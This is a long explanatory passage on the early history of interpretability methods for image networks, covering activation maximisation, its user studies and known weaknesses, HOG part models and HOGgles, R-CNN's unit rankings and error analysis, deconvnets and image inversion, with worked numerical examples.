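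Le and colleagues chose the unit and the threshold on the same images they used for the reported score, which inflates the score slightly. But selection alone does not explain the result, because they picked the best unit of the untrained network the same way and it reached only 67.0%. They then removed every training frame in which the program had found a face and trained the network again. The best unit's score fell to 72.5%, so the faces in the videos did contribute to the result.

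The faces and the other pictures came from different collections, so a unit could still score well by responding to some other difference between them, such as how the photographer framed the subject. The body test avoids this problem because all its images came from a single collection. The best unit on that test reached 76.7%.

Dean and Ng also credited the unlabelled images with a 70% improvement in object recognition. After further training with labels, the network chose the correct category from about 22,000 in ImageNet for 15.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. However, when Le and colleagues trained the same network with labels alone, it reached 13.6%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement, without using the unlabelled images.

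### Computing the image that excites a unit most

The method behind the face and cat pictures is activation maximisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced it under this name because collections of strongly activating images leave a person guessing what the images have in common and which part of each one matters. They searched among all possible images instead. With the network's weights $\theta$ fixed, they looked for

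$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta,x)$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation (before any final squashing function) and $\|x\|$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The norm has to be fixed because doubling every pixel value doubles a weighted sum, so without a limit the best image would be infinitely bright.

The search starts from random pixels. The program uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, moves the image a small step in that direction, and rescales it to the norm $\rho$. It repeats these steps until the activation stops rising. This is gradient ascent, and it works like training except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights.

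For a linear unit one can find the answer by hand. Take three pixels, weights $w=(2,-1,2)$ and $\rho=1$. The activation is $w\cdot x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the image and the weights. Both lengths are fixed, so the activation is largest when the angle is zero, that is, when the image is the weight vector divided by its own length:

$$x^*=\frac{w}{\|w\|}=\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right),\qquad w\cdot x^*=3$$

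Gradient ascent approaches the maximum quickly. The gradient is always $w$ itself. Starting from $(0,1,0)$, where the activation is −1, a step of size 1 leads to $(2,0,2)$, which rescales to $(0.71,0,0.71)$ and gives an activation of 2.83. The next step, after rescaling, leads to $(0.68,-0.25,0.68)$ and an activation of 2.99. AlexNet's printed first-layer filters are solutions of the same kind.

For higher layers there is no such formula, and the search could settle on a pattern that excited the unit far less than the best one would. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points for each unit, in three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of photographs. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units in the layer and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for.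 But with patches of 20×20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern.

Le and colleagues applied the method to a much larger network with $\rho=1$. They acknowledged that the search might miss the best image, so they printed the result beside the 48 test images that excited the face unit most. The result looked like a face. This is useful evidence because the picture doesn't depend on which photographs were in the test set, and photographers' framing habits didn't directly influence the search.

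The picture does not show the unit's invariances, though. Consider a pooling unit that outputs $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for an image of two pixels, $a$ and $b$. With the norm fixed at 1, every allowed image gives the maximum output of 1, including $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,-1)$. A single search returns one of these images without showing that the others would do equally well. To find out whether the face unit tolerated changes of position and size, Le and colleagues had to shift and rescale ten photographs of faces. They tested rotation with ten more faces turning in three dimensions. They reported that the average activation held up well.

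The picture also omits other things that excite the unit. If a unit's response peaked at 10 for faces and 9 for bicycle wheels, a search that worked perfectly would return a face, and a reader would have no reason to think of wheels. Photographs don't fully solve this problem. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that the nine photographs that excite a unit most may all show only one of the several things it prefers. The face unit could have had other preferences too. Many of the mistakes reflected in its score could have been false alarms, and the face picture doesn't show what caused them.

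### Making the pictures look natural

Researchers soon applied the method to convolutional networks, including to whole classes. On these networks, the plain search often produces a fine speckle that is meaningless to people. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares it to the patterns in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly on purpose so that a network misclassifies them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) explain in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that training only determines what a network does with natural images. Its behaviour on all other arrangements of pixels is therefore essentially unspecified, and an unrestricted search goes wherever the activation is highest.

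The remedy is a prior, an extra condition that makes the result look more like a photograph. Instead of maximising $h(x)$ alone, one maximises

$$C\,h(x)-R(x)$$

where $R$ is large for unnatural images and $C$ sets the balance between the two. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one penalty on extreme pixel values and another on differences between neighbouring pixels. With squared differences, the speckled row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. They also shifted the image by a few random pixels during the search, a trick that Google researchers had introduced in 2015. Speckle that works only in one exact position doesn't survive this. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presented further priors, which included blurring the image and setting small pixel values to zero.

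The prior made the pictures much easier to recognise but harder to interpret as evidence. Smooth outlines in a picture may come from the unit or from the penalty on rough ones. The unit responded most strongly to the speckle. Excluding the speckle is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network handles photographs, but then the picture should help people predict what the network does with them, which researchers can test.

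### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on middle layers. They used Inception V1, a later convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a popular 2017 version of activation maximisation. Participants saw synthetic images that excited a feature map very strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the synthetic images do contain useful information. With real photographs that strongly or weakly excited the same map instead, accuracy rose to 92%, and people answered almost four seconds faster on average.

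People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than others. It also made little difference whether the researchers had picked feature maps with especially clear pictures. But the researchers had deliberately made the task easy by taking one photograph from the top of the map's range and the other from the bottom.

People might also succeed at the task without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a later version of the task in which the weakly activating images make it easy to rule out one of the two photographs, even though it's hard to say what the unit responds to. It describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, accuracy should then drop to 50%. This objection can't explain all of the earlier results, since Borowski and colleagues also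 tested people with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. In that test, people were right about 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made the task harder. Supporters of synthetic images had argued that these images could separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit needs, but a synthetic image might show only the eye. To test this argument, the researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey-looking square over a different place. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible.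 People had to say which copy excited the unit more.

| Help given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, or other combinations and variants | 66–67% |

The differences between the kinds of help were negligible. Even a fixed rule, such as choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, was right 63% of the time. The squares were all the same size, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Even so, synthetic images did not show their claimed advantage over photographs.

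These results concern one method, and newer ones may do better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports a similar test of a new prior called MACO on three networks. In the data from 174 participants, reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), both the kind of picture and the network affected how often people were right. No group saw photographs as reference images, so the study can't show whether MACO's pictures work better than photographs.

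*VITAL* (2025) brings the activations for a synthetic image closer to those for real images. In its user study, 58 people took part in several tasks, the hardest of which was to describe a picture in a word or short phrase. Descriptions of VITAL's pictures had a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher than descriptions of MACO's. This suggests that VITAL's pictures are easier to name, but a picture that is easy to name can still be a poor guide to what the unit does.

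### Pictures unrelated to what a unit does

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built units for which the picture is no guide at all. They started from a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, which is easy because the search starts from noise. With a very large constant $k$, one can write their new unit $A$ as

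$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During activation maximisation, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. When the researchers did this to the whole last layer of Inception V1, the share of images it classified correctly on its first guess fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

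This takes deliberate work, and nobody suspects Le's team of anything like it. But ordinary networks also respond to synthetic images in unusual ways. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain responses. The optimised image excited the model's version of the brain's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did, so a stronger "face" response evidently doesn't always mean a better face.

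Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked whether synthetic images activate a unit through the same intermediate processing as photographs. They made images for the class units of an unaltered Inception V1 and compared the activations these caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored about 0, meaning that the activations from a synthetic cat were no closer to those from cat photographs than the activations from an aeroplane photograph were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because synthetic images may have odd colours and textures, but the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, which a synthetic cat should share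 with photographs of cats.

They also proved that the problem is partly unavoidable. Suppose someone knows only the images that give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and those two values. Guessing that the unit's activation on any other image is halfway between them is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a network with the same two images and values on which the error can be at least that large.

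The theorem depends on how one limits the search. Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary between 0 and 1 and don't fix the norm. Units with weights $(2,-1,2)$ and $(3,-1,1)$ then share the best image $(1,0,1)$, with activation 4, and the worst image $(0,1,0)$, with activation −1, but their activations for $(1,0,0)$ are 2 and 3. With Erhan's norm limit, the best images would differ, and a linear unit's best image would reveal its weights. The norm limit doesn't help in this way for the nonlinear units in higher layers, as the pooling unit above shows. The theorem also concerns worst-case guarantees, so it's compatible with people predicting trained units correctly 82% of the time.

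Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures, always together with photographs, to get ideas about a unit but not to confirm them. Le and colleagues, however, had already chosen the face unit by its score on labelled images when they presented its picture as confirmation that it "learns the concept of faces".

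## R-CNN, a learned object detector, 2013

Object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image, still depended in 2013 on the kind of hand-designed features that Le had complained about. Those features let researchers draw a detector's weights as a picture, in which a bicycle or a person was often recognisable. In the same month as Le's talk, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published R-CNN, which replaced the hand-designed features with AlexNet's activations. R-CNN found objects far more accurately, but its weights could not be drawn as such a picture.

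### Detectors with weights that people could draw

The standard features were histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, which Dalal and Triggs introduced in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). The program divides an image into small square cells, for example 8×8 pixels each. At each pixel it measures how strongly the brightness changes and in which direction. It adds up the strengths for each direction within a cell, then divides these totals by the overall strength in the surrounding area.

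A cell with one vertical edge gives a large number for left-to-right change and small numbers for the other directions. The numbers barely change if the edge moves a pixel or two within the cell, or if the scene is dark. An edge from 0.50 to 0.52 gives about the same result as one from 0 to 1, as long as everything around it is equally faint.

Dalal and Triggs's detector was a single template with one weight for each direction in each cell. The program slid it over the image at many sizes and computed a weighted sum at every position. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, describe the method that succeeded it. A coarse "root" filter covers the whole object, and finer filters cover its parts, each attached to the root by a kind of spring. For a root at position $p_0$, the score is

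$$F_0\cdot h(p_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p_i}\big[F_i\cdot h(p_i)-d_i\cdot(\Delta x,\Delta y,\Delta x^2,\Delta y^2)\big]+b$$

where $F_i$ are the filters, $h(p_i)$ the HOG features under filter $i$, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ the part's displacement from its rest position, $d_i$ the stiffness of its spring and $b$ a constant. Suppose a wheel filter gives 2 at its rest position and 3 two cells to the right, and the spring costs 0.2 per squared cell. The better position is the one on the right, because 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. One category can have several such models. In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, Felzenszwalb and colleagues use one for bicycles from the side and another for bicycles from the front, and the side model can stretch to fit a wheelie.

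Each detection comes with the positions of its parts. Its score is an exact sum over filters and springs, so anyone can work out how much each HOG cell added. But the parts are not guaranteed to mean anything, because people supplied only boxes around whole objects, and the training program placed eight parts where the root filter had its strongest weights. The usual drawings of the filters also leave out the negative weights, which lower the score.

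The main test for these detectors was PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest on photographs with 20 categories of object. A box is correct if the area it shares with a human-drawn box is at least half the area the two cover together. The contest ranks all of a detector's boxes for a category by score and calculates, at each correct box, the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is the mean of these shares over all the objects in the test photographs, with a zero for each missed object. If there are three dogs and the detector's ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, in that order, the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 56%, apart from a small smoothing step. On VOC 2010, part models averaged 33.4% over the 20 categories.

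### Why sea water looked like a car

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013), in *HOGgles*, start from a photograph in which a part model gave a high "car" score to a patch of sea water. The patch looks nothing like a car. To find out what had gone wrong, they turned its HOG features back into an image. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of an image $x$, and $y$ for those of the patch, the aim is to find

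$$\phi^{-1}(y)=\arg\min_x\|\phi(x)-y\|^2$$

Many images have the same features, so there is no exact answer, and a direct search over pixels worked badly. Their main method learns about a thousand pairs of patterns from about a million samples. Each pair has a small pattern of pixels and a matching pattern of HOG features. To invert $y$, the method approximates it as a weighted sum of a few HOG patterns, then adds the matching pixel patterns with the same weights. If $y$ is roughly 0.7 of one HOG pattern plus 0.3 of another, the picture is 0.7 of the first pixel pattern plus 0.3 of the second.

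When Vondrick and colleagues turned a detector's features back into pictures, the patch of sea water it had mistaken for a car looked like a car. Other confident false detections of cars, chairs and people also looked like those objects, even though the original photographs included buses and cherries. The researchers concluded that the features caused these errors and that better training or more data would probably not remove them.

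The pictures alone do not quite prove this. The pixel patterns come from ordinary photographs, so they can fill in details that are missing from the features. A colour version trained by the team often made grass and sky the right colour, although HOG records edges and not colours. A car-like outline could also come partly from the patterns.

Vondrick and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of a few pictures. They took about 5,000 high-scoring part-model windows per category, of which around 20% were correct, and asked people to judge the HOG pictures instead. With 25 people per window, the average precision was:

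| | Part model | People with HOG pictures | People with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 51% | 63% | 96% |
| Cats | 58% | 78% | not tested |
| Cars | 87% | 83% | not tested |
| People | 79% | 69% | not tested |

For chairs, the drop from 96% to 63% suggests that HOG discards a lot of what distinguishes a chair. Some of the loss may come from the inversion, since a much slower method that ran for days recovered finer detail. For cats, people looking at pictures made from the same features did 20 points better than the part model, so better training might have removed some of the model's false alarms. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because every wrong window in the test was one it had already scored highly.

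The usual drawings of HOG features were hard to read. In another test, people had to say which of the 20 categories a drawing of a single window showed, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. Online workers were right 19% of the time, and doctoral students in computer vision at MIT 23%. With the new pictures, online workers were right 38% of the time, though people recognised bicycles better in the old drawings. A trained template may be easier to read than a single window because it combines many examples.

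Hand-designed features were easier to analyse than AlexNet's, but they were not transparent. Researchers had designed every step of HOG and could explain the reason for each, but they couldn't explain why a detector had marked sea water as a car until someone built a tool to find out.

### How R-CNN finds objects

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wanted to settle a question that people had argued about at the 2012 ImageNet workshop: would AlexNet's success at naming photographs carry over to finding objects in PASCAL VOC? Girshick had worked on part models himself. R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network), processes a photograph in five steps:

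1. A separate program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of any kind.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes the box around each region to 227×227 pixels, whatever its shape, including a border of 16 pixels of surroundings.
3. A copy of AlexNet turns each of these images into 4,096 activations, those of layer 7.
4. For each category, a linear classifier multiplies the activations by its own 4,096 weights and adds up the products. Where boxes of the same category overlap too much, R-CNN keeps only the one with the highest score.
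5. Another set of linear formulas corrects the position and size of the box.

The fifth step uses the activations after the last pooling, a layer known as pool5. For a proposed box with centre $P_x$ and width $P_w$, the corrected values are

$$\hat G_x=P_x+P_w\,d_x,\qquad \hat G_w=P_w\,e^{d_w}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_w$ are weighted sums of the pool5 activations. If a box is 100 pixels wide with its centre at 200, and the sums are 0.1 and 0.2, the centre moves to 210 and the width grows to 122. Height and vertical position work the same way.

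VOC had too few labelled boxes to train such a large network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues therefore first trained it on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. They then replaced its last layer with a new one for the 20 VOC categories plus "background" and continued training on the stretched regions, a step they call fine-tuning. Finally, they trained the linear classifiers. Much of this came from trial and error. One such choice was to treat a region as a negative example for a classifier if it overlapped the object by less than 0.3. Raising that limit to 0.5 reduced mean average precision by 5 points, and lowering it to 0 reduced it by 4.

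On VOC 2010, the results in per cent were:

| | All 20 categories | Dogs | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part models | 33.4 | 17.8 | 35.5 |
| Hand-designed features on the same kind of regions | 35.1 | 36.5 | 21.8 |
| R-CNN without box correction | 50.2 | 66.6 | 30.5 |
| R-CNN | 53.7 | 70.0 | 35.9 |

The system in the second row is the most useful comparison because it also used selective search. R-CNN's 15-point lead over it before box correction must therefore come from how R-CNN processed the regions afterwards. This fits the HOGgles team's advice to work on better features. However, R-CNN also learned its features from a million extra labelled photographs. It was hardly better than part models at detecting bottles.

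These figures are from the final version of the paper. Girshick and colleagues report that the first version had a mean average precision of 48% on VOC 2007. Later changes to the fine-tuning, the border and the boxes raised it to 58.5%, compared with 33.7% for part models. On ImageNet's own detection task, which has 200 categories, R-CNN's average precision ranged from 88.5% for butterflies to 2.5% for rubber erasers. It was 3.0% for ladles, which had also been difficult for AlexNet in 2012.

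### Ranking millions of regions by one unit

Girshick and colleagues also wanted to know what the network's units responded to. Zeiler and Fergus were visualizing this by running a network's layers in reverse, and the R-CNN team proposed a simpler method to use alongside theirs. They treated a single pool5 unit as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million regions from the VOC 2007 test photographs, sorted the regions by activation, removed near-duplicates and printed the top 16.

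The units in a feature map share their weights, so pool5's 256 maps contain only 256 different kinds of unit. The main figure shows six units. One responded most strongly to people, one to text and one to red blobs. Another responded strongly to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The last two responded to shiny reflections and to triangular structures with windows. An appendix shows 20 units, each with the 24 image regions that activated it most strongly.

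The team chose the six units as "a representative sample of what the network learns". They don't say how they chose them or how many of the 256 units couldn't be described in a similar way, so a reader can't check how representative the sample is. They cautiously suggest that the network combines a small number of units tuned to particular classes with many others that jointly represent shape, texture, colour and material.

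Real regions can't contain the speckle of synthetic images, and they also show the variety in what a unit responds to. If the team had averaged the regions or computed a single best image, the dog faces and the dots would probably have blended into one odd image, or one of them would have disappeared. The unit may respond to something the two have in common, since two eyes and a nose are three dark dots on a lighter background, but the display isn't enough to tell.

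Sixteen regions out of 10 million don't show what else activates a unit, or how often it misses what it seems to detect. Le and colleagues had scored their face unit on labelled images. The Berkeley team called their unit a detector but didn't test it this way, although they could have. VOC's test photographs have a human-drawn box around every person, and the team used average precision to score R-CNN itself. Szegedy and colleagues soon raised a more basic objection, that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret.

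### Which layers carried over to the new task

The team also compared the network's last three layers. They trained the linear classifiers on the activations of each layer in turn, before and after fine-tuning, and measured the mean average precision on VOC 2007 without box correction:

| Input to the classifiers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool5 | 44.2% | 47.3% | 3.1 |
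| Fully connected 6 | 46.2% | 53.1% | 6.9 |
| Fully connected 7 | 44.7% | 54.2% | 9.5 |

Before fine-tuning, removing layer 7 eliminated 29% of the network's weights and slightly raised its object-detection score. Even pool5, which depends on only 6% of the weights, scored within 2 points of the best layer and more than 10 points above part models. AlexNet's convolutional layers had evidently learned features useful beyond the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

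Fine-tuning helped the fully connected layers much more than pool5. Girshick and colleagues take this to mean that the pool5 features are general, and that fine-tuning mostly trains the layers above to use them for the new task. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out another. Fine-tuning changed every layer, so some of layer 7's gain may come from changes in the convolutional layers that a linear classifier on pool5 could not exploit. Fixing the convolutional layers and fine-tuning only the rest would have separated the two effects. "General" also has a limited meaning here, because both collections consist of ordinary photographs of objects, many from Flickr.

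The comparison also doesn't show how the complete network uses its layers. Each row uses newly trained classifiers, so it measures how well a weighted sum of one layer's activations can separate the categories. A layer could contain the information needed to separate them even if the original network doesn't rely on it.

### The mistakes that remained

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorts a detector's false alarms into four kinds. The first is localisation error, where a box is on an object of the right category but overlaps it by at least 0.1 and less than 0.5, or is a second box on an object that already has one. The second is confusion with a similar category, such as a "dog" box on a cat. The third is confusion with a dissimilar category, such as a "bottle" box on a person. The fourth is confusion with the background, which covers all other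 false alarms, including boxes on objects outside the 20 categories.

In part models for animals, similar animals caused 51% of the top false alarms and the background caused 22%. Bottle detectors often marked people because bottles and people have similar outlines.

When Girshick and colleagues applied the method to R-CNN, they found that badly placed boxes made up a much larger share of its errors than of part models' errors. They concluded that R-CNN's features distinguish categories and background much better than HOG does. The share can be larger even if R-CNN placed its boxes no worse than part models did. If 20 of 100 errors are badly placed boxes and better features remove 60 of the other 80, their share rises from 20% to 50%.

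The breakdown helped the team improve the detector. They suspected that the boxes were bad because the proposed regions often fit loosely and because a network trained to name whole photographs learns to ignore an object's exact position. In response, they added the box correction, which raised the mean average precision by 3 to 4 points.

In November 2014 Hoiem and colleagues warned that their software had miscalculated some summary plots of how the mix of errors changes further down the ranking for groups such as animals or vehicles. R-CNN's published breakdown uses plots of how the mix changes, so its exact shares for each type of error may be wrong. The gain from correcting the boxes doesn't depend on those plots.

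### Explaining one false detection

Suppose R-CNN puts a "dog" box on a cat that is lying on a spotted cushion. Hoiem's method classifies this as confusion with a similar category, which describes how the box relates to the human labels but doesn't give the cause. For a badly placed box, researchers can also check the 2,000 proposed regions. If none of them fits the object, the error comes from selective search, not the network. Such failures are uncommon on PASCAL VOC, where about 98% of objects have a proposal that overlaps them by at least half.

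Researchers could also break down the cat's "dog" score exactly, since it is a sum of 4,096 products. Listing the products would show which layer-7 units contributed most, but not why this cat activated them, which depends on seven layers of weights. The same kind of list for a part model would show the contributions of HOG cells, which a few lines of arithmetic connect to the pixels.

Inverting the activations, as Vondrick's team did for the sea water, might help. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a later version of their work, also tried the method on features from deep networks. If the inverted image of the cat looked like a dog, that would suggest the two had become hard to tell apart by that layer, but it wouldn't show which weights were responsible.

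Putting R-CNN's classifiers on pool5 lowers mean average precision by about 7 points, but it would also let one put the top-ranked regions beside each large contribution to the score. If much of the "dog" score came from the unit that responds to dog faces and arrays of dots, one would then need to find out whether the cat's face or the spots on the cushion had activated it. The unit's position in its map would hardly help, because its receptive field can be as large as 195×195 of the 227×227 pixels, which would usually include both.

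## Deconvolution, occlusion and layer removal, 2013

The R-CNN team printed the cropped image regions that activated a unit most, but readers couldn't tell which part of a crop the unit responded to. Zeiler and Fergus, at New York University, had a method for picking out that part. They used it to find faults in AlexNet and built a better network. They also covered parts of photographs to see when the network's prediction changed, and trained versions of AlexNet with whole layers missing.

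### Running the layers in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus call their method a deconvnet, short for deconvolutional network. Zeiler had used deconvnets in 2011 to learn features from unlabelled images. Here the deconvnet reuses the weights of the network under study and learns nothing itself.

The program first runs the network on a photograph as usual. At each max-pooling step it also records which of the neighbouring numbers was the largest, and these records are called switches. To examine one activation, it then works downwards:

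1. Keep the chosen activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Unpool, which means putting each number back in the place its switch recorded, with zeros around it. (Layers without pooling skip this step.)
3. Rectify, as on the way up.
4. Filter with the transposed weights. Each weight now carries a number from the feature map down to the inputs it came from. In practice the program convolves with the same filter, flipped vertically and horizontally.
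5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

The white post from the six-by-six example is enough to follow the arithmetic. After the ReLU, the top left 2×2 neighbourhood had 1 and 0 in its upper row and 2 and 0 in its lower row. Pooling kept the 2, and the switch recorded "bottom left". Starting from this 2 alone, the steps give:

```
kept      unpooled      picture
2 0       0 0 0 0        0  0  0  0  0  0
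0 0       2 0 0 0       -2  0  2  0  0  0
          0 0 0 0       -2  0  2  0  0  0
          0 0 0 0       -2  0  2  0  0  0
                         0  0  0  0  0  0
                         0  0  0  0  0  0
```

The picture is the filter, multiplied by 2 and placed where it matched the image. Unlike a crop of the image, it lacks the white pixels in column 2 and has a light pixel just above the top of the post, where the image has a black one.

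Placing the pattern requires the switch as well as the pooled value of 2. A neighbourhood with 0 and 2 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row would also pool to 2, but its switch would place the pattern one pixel higher and one pixel further right. Part of every deconvnet picture therefore comes from the photograph, through the switches.

Rectification starts to matter in the second layer. Suppose a second-layer unit has an activation of 5, a weight of 1 on one first-layer map and a weight of −2 on another. Filtering sends 5 down to the first map and −10 to the second, and the ReLU then sets the −10 to zero. The picture therefore shows what excited the unit and omits what would have suppressed it. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the rule used in backpropagation, which blocks the signal only at units that were inactive in the forward pass, but found that it made the pictures much less clear.

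### What the pictures showed

The published pictures cover a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5 of the improved network. For each map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations on ImageNet's validation photographs and printed their deconvnet pictures beside the corresponding patches of the photographs. This random subset is a better basis for general claims than the R-CNN team's six units.

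| Layer | What the maps responded to, with examples |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and edges combined with colours |
| 3 | Similar textures, such as meshes, and text |
| 4 | Things more specific to a class, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The patches for one layer-5 map seem to have little in common, since the objects in the foreground are all different. The deconvnet pictures leave these objects out and show the grass behind them. This would have been hard to guess from the patches, so the method clearly added something here. The pictures also suggest that the network picks up information about backgrounds, which would help it recognize things people usually photograph on grass. Zeiler and Fergus don't report testing this map on grass alone, or on the same objects without grass.

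The layer 5 pictures are less informative than they look. A picture of a keyboard has a keyboard's outline partly because the switches put each piece back where it was in the photograph. A unit that responded to a dense patch of keys of any shape could produce much the same picture.

The pair also found that the maps in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. In a separate test they moved, enlarged and rotated five photographs. Small changes had a dramatic effect on the first layer's activations and a much milder one on layer 7's. The probability of the correct class stayed stable when they moved or enlarged a picture, but generally not when they rotated it, unless the object looked similar after rotation.

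### Repairing AlexNet's first two layers

AlexNet's first-layer filters move across the image four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. Steps this large can cause aliasing, in which the filters' output contains patterns that are not in the image. Suppose a filter responds to fine stripes that repeat every five pixels. Readings at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 fall at five different points in the stripe pattern, and the sequence starts again only at pixel 20, so the next layer receives a broad pattern that repeats every 20 pixels. Zeiler and Fergus saw signs of aliasing in their pictures of AlexNet's second layer. They also noticed that the first layer lacked filters for patterns of medium fineness.

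Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. With the smaller stride, the layer samples stripes that repeat every five pixels more than twice per repeat, which is enough to avoid aliasing. The layer's output grew from 55×55 to 110×110 positions, and new pictures of the second layer no longer showed aliasing. A single network's top-5 error on the validation images fell to 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet.

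This is good evidence that looking inside a network can help people improve it. It is harder to tell how much of the 1.6 points came from the repair, because the new network differed in other ways. It also had a stride of 2 in the second layer, and it ran on a single graphics card, so Zeiler and Fergus removed the restricted connections that AlexNet's two cards had imposed on the later layers. They don't report testing these changes separately.

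The deconvnet revealed the aliasing, but researchers could view the first-layer filters directly and see that medium-frequency ones were missing. Giving layers 3 to 5 more feature maps, a change that didn't depend on visualization, reduced the error further, to 16.0%.

### What a whole layer keeps

Zeiler and Fergus name a general shortcoming of the deconvnet, which is that it shows one activation at a time. The activations of a layer taken together may hold much more than any of these pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, tried to recover the photograph from all of them at once. If $\Phi_0$ stands for a layer's activations on the original photograph, they look for

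$$x^*=\arg\min_x \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, like the one in activation maximisation, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The search starts from noise and uses no switches. As Mahendran and Vedaldi put it, a deconvnet looks at how a network gets an output, while inversion looks at what information the output preserves.

They applied this to each layer of a close copy of AlexNet. Images recovered from the convolutional layers still look like the photograph, though they get fuzzier with each layer. Images recovered from the fully connected layers contain similar parts in a different arrangement. For a photograph of a flamingo, the images from the top layers show several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes. The network represents these images in nearly the same way as the original.

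With a weak penalty, the search matched the activations just as well, but the images barely resembled anything natural. So the flamingos are partly a result of the penalty, like the pictures from activation maximisation.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the photograph from the activations with the smallest possible squared error per pixel. The best prediction is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activations. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the decoder predicts grey, so blur in its output shows which details the layer has lost.

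The decoder's images were blurry from layer 6 upwards, but they showed objects in the right colours and roughly the right positions, even when the decoder received only the 1,000 class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same layers had lost both the colours and the positions.

The two results are compatible because the methods minimise different errors. On HOG features, Mahendran and Vedaldi report an error of 28% for their method and 66% for HOGgles, measured by how well the recovered image reproduces the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error in pixels and got 63% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, 61% for HOGgles and 24% for their own decoder. Colour probably has only a small effect on AlexNet's upper activations. If so, a search that matches the activations can get the colour wrong and still match them closely, while a trained decoder can learn to recover colour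 from that small effect.

A decoder can also fill in details missing from the features it is given. Like the colour version of HOGgles, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder often got the colours of grass and sky right from HOG features. But when they recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and then blue, the decoder recovered the colour from the class scores. Filling in a typical colour can't explain that result, since apples are not normally blue.

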